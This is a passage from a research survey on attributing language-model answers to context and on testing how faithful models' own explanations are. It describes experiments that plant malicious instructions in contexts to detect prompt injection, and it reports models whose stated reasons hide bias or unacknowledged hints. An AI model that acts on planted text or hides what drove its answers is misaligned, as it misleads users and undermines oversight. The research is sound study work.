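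| Score for each sentence | Ferry (either sentence is enough) | Heights (both sentences are needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability when only this sentence is missing | 0 | 0.8 |
| Rise in probability when only this sentence is present | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same in both cases, so an editor who wants to know whether they can safely remove a sentence needs the top row.

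### ContextCite

The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, ContextCite, deletes many sources at once and works out their separate effects statistically:

1. Make random versions of the context, keeping each source with probability one half.
2. For each version, calculate the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from a baseline plus one weight for each source present.
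4. Use the weights as attribution scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits answers that depend on only a few sentences, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common. It also limits the computation required, because the number of random versions needed grows only slowly with the length of the context. In one of their examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and their effects on the log-odds were roughly additive.

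The ferry example shows why the method uses log-odds. Fitting a straight line to the probabilities of the four possible versions gives each sentence a weight of 0.4, with a baseline of 0.3. The line predicts a probability of 0.3 with neither sentence, 0.7 with one and an impossible 1.1 with both. Predictions made in log-odds always convert back to probabilities between 0 and 1. Fitting the line to the log-odds instead, without the LASSO penalty, gives 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96.

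These predictions are possible but wrong, since the true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. A sum of separate effects can't represent a case where either source is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest setting aside a few ablations to test the fit.

The problem gets worse the more often a page repeats a fact, because each mention then appears less important. If five sentences gave the ferry's last year, each would have a Shapley value of 0.8 / 5 = 0.16. In a linear fit to the probabilities, each would get a weight of only 0.05, because a sentence changes the probability only when the other four are missing, which happens in one random version out of 16.

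### Checking the scores

One of the two ways Cohen-Wang and colleagues check scores is the top-k log-probability drop, which is the fall in the answer's log-probability after deleting the k highest-scoring sources. A bigger drop means the method found sources with more influence on the answer. In the ferry example, the top-1 drop is 0 whichever sentence is deleted, and the top-2 drop is log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2.

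The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about random deletions. For each of several new ablations, the experimenter adds up the scores of the sources that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these totals and the answer's actual probabilities. It equals 1 if the two orders match, so the test is lenient. Equal scores for the two ferry sentences give a correlation of 0.82 over the four possible versions, even though the linear fit gets every probability wrong.

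In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for summarising news articles. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention weights, which record how strongly a model links one token to another, did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi. ContextCite's predictions were less accurate when the sources were single words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do. The 32 ablations take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but they can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the answer.

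Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to verify and improve answers, and also to look for malicious instructions they had hidden in the context. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In one apparent miss, the planted text was supposed to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. That ranking was probably correct, because the model refused even without the planted text.

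### Faster leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out is slow on long contexts because it needs a run for every source. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine three shortcuts:

- A model's calculations for the start of a prompt don't depend on what comes later, so a program can store them and redo only the part after each deletion. In practice this made the method 1.6 times as fast.
- The program can delete whole paragraphs first, then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered.
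- A small model from the same family can stand in for the large one and calculate how probable the large model's answer is.

Together, the shortcuts could make leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, and scoring an answer then took about a thirtieth as long as generating it. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The effect of deleting a paragraph was close to the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences, with a correlation of 0.97. This suggests that sentences in the same paragraph seldom duplicated each other in HotpotQA, the dataset used.

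Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matches ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. But they define accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite isn't designed to reproduce. AttriBoT would also give both ferry sentences a score near zero. And if a small model with a seventieth of the parameters produces nearly the same scores as the large one, the scores probably reflect which sentences make the answer probable for any model in the family, more than how the large model arrived at it.

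*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that needs the same number of runs however long the prompt is. It gives each source a masking level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked), and raising the level weakens the source's influence on the model's attention layers. The method calculates how the answer's log-probability responds as all the levels move in a random direction, and uses these rates of change to extrapolate to the complete removal of one source. Several random directions are enough to estimate every source's effect.

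Estimating all the scores to within error ε takes on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε runs, so halving the error roughly doubles the work. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better. Their guarantee relies on a stability assumption that the later terms in the extrapolation shrink quickly.

Liaw and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt of 12 short passages with Llama-3.2-1B. The question was what colour a coating turns when heated, and one passage contained the answer. They measured that passage's effect directly and found that the terms for the other passages shrank as required, at least over the first four. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that 12 ordinary deletions might have been faster. Nobody knows yet how much time the method would save on a long prompt with a large model. The method still estimates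 the leave-one-out score, so it has the same difficulty with repeated facts.

### Finding planted text in long contexts

TracLLM, by Wang and colleagues, searches for the K most influential texts in a long context. It splits the context into groups, scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring groups, halves them, and repeats until every group contains one text. When it uses Shapley values, it averages only a group's largest contributions, for example the top fifth. This would give each ferry sentence 0.8 instead of 0.4, so the scores would no longer add up to the total effect.

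To test the methods, Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions five times in each long document, or added five false texts per question to a database that the model consulted. The table shows precision (the share of flagged texts that were malicious) and the time per answer with Llama 3.1-8B. Documents in the first test, MuSiQue, average about 11,000 words. In the second, Natural Questions, the model received 50 short texts.

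| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, seconds | Natural Questions, precision | Natural Questions, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each text on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite (500 ablations) | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

TracLLM did best or tied for best on both tests, but on MuSiQue the simplest method matched it in about a hundredth of the time. That method gives the model one text at a time and checks how probable the answer is. It did well because any one of the five planted texts was usually enough to produce the false answer. This is also the worst case for leave-one-out. The simple method would fail on the question about heights, where neither sentence is enough on its own.

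Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values and a large enough K, their search finds all the responsible texts when any one of them is enough or when all of them are necessary. Many real answers probably fall between the two cases.

### Influence that passes through the model's own reasoning

The methods so far look for a direct link between the prompt and the statement in question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that this can miss sources when a statement follows from an earlier part of the response. For example, a model may write, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The experimenter keeps the first sentence in place, and the second follows from it. Deleting the birth year from the context may therefore have little effect on the probability of "34", and ContextCite may find no source for it. This is common when models write out long chains of reasoning.

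*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence through the text a model generates before its answer. Its method, CAGE, uses an existing attribution method to score each generated sentence against the prompt and everything the model has already written. It sets negative scores to zero, scales the rest to add up to 1, and multiplies the shares along each path back to the prompt. Suppose "He is 34 years old" gets 80% of its score from "He was born in 1990" and 20% from today's date in the prompt. If the birth sentence comes entirely from a biography in the prompt, the biography gets 0.8 and the date 0.2. A method that attributes the age directly to the prompt, ignoring the generated text, would credit only the date.

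Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences added. They measured the fraction of necessary sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. However, the best result was 0.64, so over a third of the necessary sentences still got too much or too little credit. In the main deletion tests, on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons.

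Both of CAGE's adjustments discard information. Setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that made the answer less probable. Scaling the scores to sum to 1 gives the prompt full credit for every statement, including any that the model wrote from memory.

One alternative is to delete a source and have the model regenerate its reasoning, but then every later step may change. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) discusses this problem for groups of models that pass messages to each other. Its method uses a language model to trace which statements in the original run support later ones. In a medical test with three agents, the method cut the number of model calls by 85.7% and ranked the agents much as a full Shapley calculation did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The results depend on which statements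 the tracing model identifies as support, so they are partly corroborative.

### Whether a low score means that the model used its memory

If a model answers from memorised knowledge and ignores the context, ContextCite should give every source a low score. But low scores don't necessarily mean that the model answered from memory. In the ferry example, both sentences score zero under leave-one-out, yet the model rarely answers "2019" when both are removed.

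Repeated facts are common in real documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents collected to answer a single query tend to overlap. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long illustrated documents, using questions whose answers earlier annotators had already located. In 19.5% of the questions in the main sample, another part of the document stated a required fact just as precisely. Among questions about financial reports, including those from an earlier sample, the figure was 54% (14 of 26).

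Yuan and colleagues then masked these passages. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 of the questions with copies. It still got 94% of these right after they masked only the marked place, and 53% after they masked every known copy. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct after the first masking but not the second, so deleting one passage at a time would not have shown that these answers depended on the document. The answers that stayed correct after both may have come from memory, from copies that nobody found or from other clues in the text.

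Removing the whole context tests memory more directly. If the answer becomes improbable, memory alone was not enough. If it stays probable, the model could have answered from memory, but it may still have used the context when it was available. Memory then acts like another copy of the fact, which the experimenter can't delete.

This test can also give misleading results when sources interact. Suppose a model gives "the ferry is still running" a probability of 0.9 without any context. The prompt contains a report that the ferry has closed, then a correction withdrawing it. The report alone lowers the probability to 0.1, the correction alone leaves it at 0.9, and the two together also give 0.9. Removing the whole context therefore doesn't change the probability, although the answer depends on the correction. The Shapley values are −0.4 for the report and 0.4 for the correction, which add up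 to zero.

Deleting a sentence can also make the text unnatural or change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. If the deleted sentence is one the model relied on in the original prompt, the model may also answer from memory instead. The answer's probability would then stay high, and the sentence would get a low score.

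Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the link between scores and memory by changing what a model knew. They scored the sources in a prompt, trained the model further on material covering the same knowledge, and scored the sources again. On Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43 (1 would mean identical rankings) for ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and a fourth method. They also gave models a mix of passages from the extra training data and passages from outside it, and the scores could not separate the two kinds.

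Trinh and colleagues call the changed rankings unfaithful because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. That is reasonable for corroborative attribution. For contributive attribution, a passage that the model no longer needs should lose some of its score, so part of the change may be correct. The failure to separate the two kinds of passage is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use low scores to detect memory. But the labels are imperfect, since a model may not remember a passage it trained on and may already know the content of one it hasn't seen.

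### Predicting deletions and explaining answers

The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score both test attributions by making further deletions from the context. A method can therefore do well on both while giving a low score to a passage whose content the model already knows, as Trinh and colleagues point out. Both tests measure how well the attribution scores predict the model's behavior when parts of the context are missing, which is only part of explaining why it answered as it did with the whole context.

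Random deletion mostly tests prompts that are very different from the original. If each of 98 sentences has a 50% chance of being kept, nearly all the random versions keep between 34 and 64 of them. A linear model can accurately predict how the output varies among these versions and still mispredict the effect of deleting one sentence from the full text. Leave-one-out measures that effect directly, but it doesn't measure the effect of deleting two sentences together.

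Even perfectly predicting the effect of every possible deletion would not fully explain an answer. Yuan and colleagues note that if two passages state the same fact, masking either or both can't reveal which one the model used. The probabilities are also for an exact wording, so a sentence that led the model to give the moon's diameter in kilometres could get a high score even if the model would have given the same diameter in metres without it.

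## Testing explanations against known causal effects

A concept is a property that can run through a whole text, such as an applicant's gender, education or experience in a CV. Researchers can measure a concept's influence by counterfactual prompting, which compares a model's output on the original text with its output on a version where the concept has a different value throughout. Deleting sentences is a poor way to measure this influence because a CV may reveal gender, for example, through a name, a pronoun and a sports club. Researchers can check an explanation against the change in output between the two versions. If a model gives the same answer whatever the applicant's experience, an explanation that attributes the answer to experience is wrong.

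### Causal concept effects

Suppose a model reads a CV and gives a probability that the applicant deserves an interview. These invented results come from running it on altered versions of three CVs:

| | 3 years' experience | 12 years' experience | Effect of experience | Effect of being male rather than female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Applicant B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
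| Applicant C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The bottom row gives the causal concept effect for this small population. In symbols, it is

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where f(X) is the model's output for text X, C is the concept, and E is the average over texts. The rows above give individual causal concept effects, which compare one actual text with its counterfactual version. "Experience matters more than gender" is a correct explanation of the model's general behaviour, but it is wrong for Applicant B.

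Deciding what else should change along with the concept is harder. Someone with nine more years of experience would probably have more certificates too. The total effect of experience includes the effect of those extra certificates, while the direct effect keeps the certificates as they were, so an explanation can be right about one effect and wrong about the other.

### Edited restaurant reviews

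No one can observe what a diner would have written after a better meal, so Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to imagine it. The workers edited restaurant reviews to change the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise and left everything else alone. For example, if a review praised the lobster and complained about a rude waiter, a worker might rewrite it to describe the waiter as friendly. This turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts, and five people rated each text from one to five stars.

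The edits make it possible to measure how a change affects the predictions of any model that predicts ratings. When an edit changed the food from bad to good, the predictions of BERT, a small language model, rose by an average of 1.90 stars, and the human ratings rose by 1.84. For noise, the predictions rose by 0.75 stars and the human ratings by 0.72.

Abraham and colleagues then tested several explanation methods and found that a simple baseline called matching beat nearly all of them. To estimate the effect of a friendlier waiter, matching finds another real review with the desired combination of good and bad aspects and compares the model's outputs on the two reviews.

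A year later, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to do the editing in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. They asked it to change one concept in a review and keep the confounding ones fixed. The estimates had an error of 0.30 to 0.32, where 0 is perfect. The best method based on matching had an error of 0.52, and picking a random review with the right value for the concept gave 0.66. On this evidence, rewriting by a language model was the best available way to explain a model without access to its internals.

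Gat and colleagues also proposed a minimum requirement called order-faithfulness, under which a method should rank one concept above another if and only if the first concept's true effect is larger. They proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals meet this requirement, whereas methods that rely only on observed data can fail it because of a hidden confounder. The guarantee holds only if the rewritten texts produce, on average, the same predictions as a true intervention, and whether a language model's rewrites do so has to be tested.

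### LIBERTy's artificial applicants, patients and nurses

In CEBaB, the reference answers depend on how people chose to edit. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the editors with structural causal models, so that equations determine what changes. They built three datasets:

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | Gender, age, race, department, seniority and two others |
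| Disease detection | A patient's post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms |
| CV screening | A job applicant's personal statement | Three levels of quality | Gender, race, age, education, experience and three others |

In the CV graph, gender, race and age all affect education, which affects experience, socioeconomic status, volunteering and certificates. Two of the equations are

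experience = 0.5 × age group + 0.3 × education + noise

certificates = 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise,

with each result rounded to a whole number and kept within its permitted range. Age group and experience run from 0 to 2, education from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and certificates are 0 or 1.

For example, an applicant in the middle age group might have left education after high school, with noise terms of 0.3 for experience and 0.1 for certificates. Experience is then 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8, which rounds to 1, or 6–10 years. Certificates are 0.15 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.25, which rounds to 0. If education changes to a doctorate and the noise stays the same, experience becomes 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.7, which rounds to 2, or 11–25 years, and certificates become 0.15 × 5 + 0.1 = 0.85, which rounds to 1. The counterfactual applicant has a doctorate, a longer career and a certificate. This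 is the same abduction, action and prediction procedure used in the seaside town example, and abduction is easy here because the computer recorded the noise.

GPT-4o then turns each list of values into a text of 300 to 350 words, using a template (an outline such as the structure of a real personal statement) and a persona with invented details such as a hobby or a family story. Both versions of a text use the same template and persona. GPT-4o always picks the most probable token, because random choices could produce two unrelated stories. The three datasets contain 3,247 pairs. Human readers found 94% of the intended values in the texts they checked, and rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 on average for plausibility as two versions of the same text.

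However, fixing the template and persona doesn't keep everything else in the text the same. In one pair that Toker and colleagues print, the only concept that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the second statement also describes her leading teams and boosting brand visibility, which the first does not mention. Toker and colleagues treat GPT-4o as part of the causal model, so by their definition these additions are an effect of her status. But someone checking a hiring model for class bias would want to exclude them.

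### How the explanation methods scored

Toker and colleagues explained the predictions of five models. They trained three small models (DeBERTa, T5 and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters) for each task, and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. They compared eight explanation methods, seven of which can explain individual predictions. Five of those use matching, which means they average the model's outputs on three similar texts that have the new value of the concept.

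The error in the table combines three measures of distance between the estimated and true effects. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which a method ranks two changes correctly by their effects, over all possible predictions and pairs of changes. If more experience raises the probability of a top rating by 0.40 and a change of gender raises it by 0.10, a method is right whenever it gives experience the higher score, even if its scores are 7 and 2.

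| Method | How it estimates the effect of a change | Error (0 is best) | Order-faithfulness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | Similarity according to a network trained on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Concept vectors | Similarity of predicted probabilities for all the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Concept matching | Same predicted values for the other concepts, with one mismatch allowed if necessary | 0.45 | 0.69 |
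| Sentence matching | Similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Pre-trained matching | Similarity according to a general-purpose network | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure | Removes traces of the concept from the model's internal state (disease data and small models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Even the best method got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Its average also benefits from including DeBERTa among the explained models, since its matching network is itself a DeBERTa trained on the same task. It had an error of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88 when explaining DeBERTa. For GPT-4o, its error was 0.48 and its order-faithfulness was 0.70, only slightly better than the concept-based methods.

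A random ordering would score about 0.5 for ranking changes. The rewrites averaged 0.49, but this is a little misleading because it includes a score of only 0.10 for Llama on the disease data. That score was probably so low because many edits left Llama's output unchanged, which produced ties, and the scoring counts a tie as an error when the true effects differ. On the other four models the rewrites averaged 0.54, and on the violence data they reached 0.65 for those models. They were also the most accurate method for GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, with an error of 0.43.

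Rewrites also did better on the easier task of ranking concepts by their overall importance to a model, with order-faithfulness of 0.77 for violence, 0.60 for CVs and 0.48 for diseases. Fine-tuned matching scored 0.86, 0.78 and 0.88. The eighth method, ConceptShap, combines Shapley values with directions in the model's internal state that represent concepts. It provides only overall rankings and scored below 0.5 on all three datasets.

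Researchers can also use the pairs to study the models themselves. Toker and colleagues report that Llama and GPT-4o reacted less to race, gender and age than the trained models did, and suspect that the developers of Llama and GPT-4o trained them to ignore such attributes. Some results from the violence data don't fit that explanation. Llama reacted about equally weakly to everything, including the nurse's department, and GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any other model.

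### Why rewriting did well on one benchmark and badly on the other

Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit text as people do. Both make the smallest change that satisfies the request, especially in a short review, so their edited texts are similar and lead to similar predictions. In LIBERTy, however, changing education also changes experience and certificates. The prompt named the concepts that might need adjusting but didn't include the equations, so Gemini had to guess how much to adjust them. Matching has an advantage because it uses 500 texts generated with those equations.

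This explanation is probably correct for the CV data, but it can't account for the disease data, where the rewrites did worst (an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36). Five of the seven symptoms in that graph don't affect any other symptom, so removing a patient's dizziness, for example, should change nothing else. Language models are supposed to be good at this kind of edit.

There are at least two other possibilities. Small edits may leave hints of the old value elsewhere in a long text, for example when a patient no longer reports weakness but still struggles to keep up with the children. Or the reference texts may be flawed, because GPT-4o writes the second version from scratch and may change other details, as it did for the marketing applicant. One could measure this by having GPT-4o write two texts from the same values with slightly different instructions and comparing the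 predictions.

The choice of prompt may also have lowered the rewrites' scores by a few points. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data and chose the one that distinguishes confounders from mediators, which they describe as the best. In their results, though, a prompt labelled "Fix All" had a slightly higher order-faithfulness, 0.58 against 0.54.

Whether rewritten texts are suitable for a study depends on which effect it is meant to measure. Having a language model change only "high school" to "doctorate" can show whether a hiring model reacts to the word, but not how it would treat people if more of them had doctorates, since those people might differ in other ways too. Agreement with human edits, as in CEBaB, is evidence only that rewrites work for the first purpose.

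LIBERTy is limited by its synthetic texts and by its graphs, which are simplified guesses about nursing, illness and hiring. As Toker and colleagues point out, the graphs needn't be true, because an explanation has to be faithful to the model and not to the world. But different equations or a different writer could still change which method ranks first. The models are also old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and the Qwen model classified only 49% of the CVs correctly, when guessing among three classes would get about a third right. A current model might write better counterfactuals, but it would still need the equations.

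### The reasons models give for their answers

Users rarely see an estimate of a causal concept effect. They usually see the model's own explanations, which may lead them to trust an answer more than they should. In *Walk the Talk*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

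Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a score called causal concept faithfulness. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept is changed or removed. A concept's effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's answer probabilities for the altered and original questions, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The researchers also count how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The score is the correlation between the effects and these frequencies, so it is close to 1 if the explanations mostly mention the concepts with the largest effects.

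One question describes two volunteers at a bake sale. A low-income man asks for help with measurements while a rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent". These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
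| How wealthy they were | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", and its explanation cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the question no longer mentioned wealth, it often picked the man who asked for help, although his actions were still ambiguous. The mention of wealth had evidently helped trigger the cautious answer, probably because of safety training. That answer was reasonable, but the explanation omitted the influence of wealth.

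The plain correlation between the two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34, because their statistical method pools information across questions to make up for the small number of concepts in each. The 90% interval still runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so a score for a single question means little. The averages over 30 questions of each type are somewhat firmer:

| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical exam questions (90% interval) |
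|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

All the scores are positive, so the explanations carry some information about what influenced the answers, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. A higher score also doesn't mean the omissions are less harmful. GPT-3.5's explanations scored higher than GPT-4o's but concealed social bias more often. In one medical question, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), but nearly always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

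LIBERTy's results don't directly undermine these scores, even though GPT-4o wrote the altered questions. Matton and colleagues define an effect as the result of changing one concept while everything else stays the same, which calls for the small edits that language models tend to make. Correlated concepts are still a problem for the scores. If two details of a patient's history point to the same diagnosis, removing either one alone may have no effect, as with the two sentences about the ferry.

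*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies a similar test to hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It reports a hidden bias when changing a concept shifts the decisions more than chance would and the model's reasons rarely mention that concept. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, summarise findings from work on these three kinds of decision. Across eight models, the unmentioned influences included gender, race and religion, and less obvious ones such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of the writing.

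### Inserted words and model size

In their own experiment, Siegel and colleagues use a cruder intervention that is easy to repeat thousands of times. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a question, check whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation contains the new word. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was asked whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors, given that another person was entering a building. The model put almost all of its probability on the answer that the text didn't settle the question. When they added the word "greyish" to describe the building, the model gave a 94% probability that the man was outdoors, and its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

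The obvious score is the share of influential words that the explanations mention. But a model could get a perfect score by copying out the whole question every time. Correlating influence with mentions prevents this, because a model that mentions everything gets no credit. The correlation has a different flaw, which matters because most insertions have no effect. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Suppose that 14 insertions out of 1,000 are influential, and compare two invented styles of explanation:

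| | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Difference between the rates | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 7 of 14 (50%) | 49 of 986 (5%) | 45 points | 0.23 |
| Detailed | 13 of 14 (93%) | 493 of 986 (50%) | 43 points | 0.10 |

The two styles separate influential words from other words about equally well, but the correlation is more than twice as high for the concise style. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths and combine the results into one score, F-AUROC. The score is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they match it perfectly.

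Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and every measure of faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task. This seems to conflict with the results of Matton and colleagues, where the oldest model scored highest, but the intervals in that study are wide and the two studies used very different questions. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense questions, where a good model's real reasons should be unobjectionable. They warn that such tests could overestimate faithfulness in cases where people would disapprove of the real reason, such as a demographic bias.

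### Whether reasoning models mention hints

A hint that gives away a supposed answer is closer to those cases. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and each time their written reasoning should mention the hint.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that it relied on the hint, and found that it did in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second classifier searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed the remaining cases to three other language models. It gave an average of 82.6%. The two disagree far more about particular kinds of hint:

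| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
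| Someone found it through unauthorised access to the answers | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint ranks second to last in one column and first in the other. A model may mention the professor, work through the question and give the professor's answer without stating that the opinion decided it. Whether this counts as disclosure depends on the purpose. The mention may be enough for someone monitoring a model for outside influences, but a faithful explanation must also identify the hint as a reason for the answer. Young did not check either classifier against human labels.

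Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.1% of its answers after the harmless paraphrases of Yang, Levy and colleagues. If all 12 models changed their answers at that rate, and a third of the changed answers landed on the suggested option by chance, that would explain about 280 of the 650 switches in the top row. If the reasoning correctly left out the hint in all of those cases, the acknowledgement rate for the others would be about 62% instead of 35.5%. This estimate is rough, and repeating each question without a hint would improve it.

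Earlier tests found much lower rates of acknowledgement. According to Young, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues (not the CausalGame team) reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit and the judging criteria differed, so the increase isn't evidence of progress. Young also found little link between size and acknowledgement across the 12 models. In OLMo, the one family with a small and a large version of similar design, the larger model acknowledged hints more often (81.0% against 56.9%), as Siegel and colleagues would predict.

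All these rates are for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and many products hide or shorten that reasoning. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and omit most of the reasoning, including any that doesn't involve a hint. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint changed it.

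## Interventions inside the model and the formal limits of causal explanation

Editing a prompt can show that a sentence or concept affects the answer, but not how the effect passes through the model. Anyone who has the model's files can investigate further by reading and changing any number in its calculations as it runs. Few other objects of study allow such precise experiments, but the results still fit more than one explanation.

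A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. A component's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular text. Each component adds its output to a running total. The model turns the final total into a score for every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

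A circuit is a set of components that work together to produce a behaviour. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers study circuits because many behaviours come from interactions across layers, which they would miss if they described each component separately.

### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Joshi and colleagues use the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Paris" and "Rome". To test whether a particular attention head affects the answer, an experimenter would:

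1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and save the head's activations.
2. Run it on the Eiffel Tower prompt and note the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but swap in the saved activations when the calculation reaches that head.
4. Let the later layers finish as usual, and compare the probabilities with those from step 2.

If the probability of "Rome" rises from 0.01 to 0.30, the head can affect the answer on this pair of prompts. Replacing the whole running total at some layer would be uninformative, because the later layers receive no other input and would produce the answer to the question about the Colosseum.

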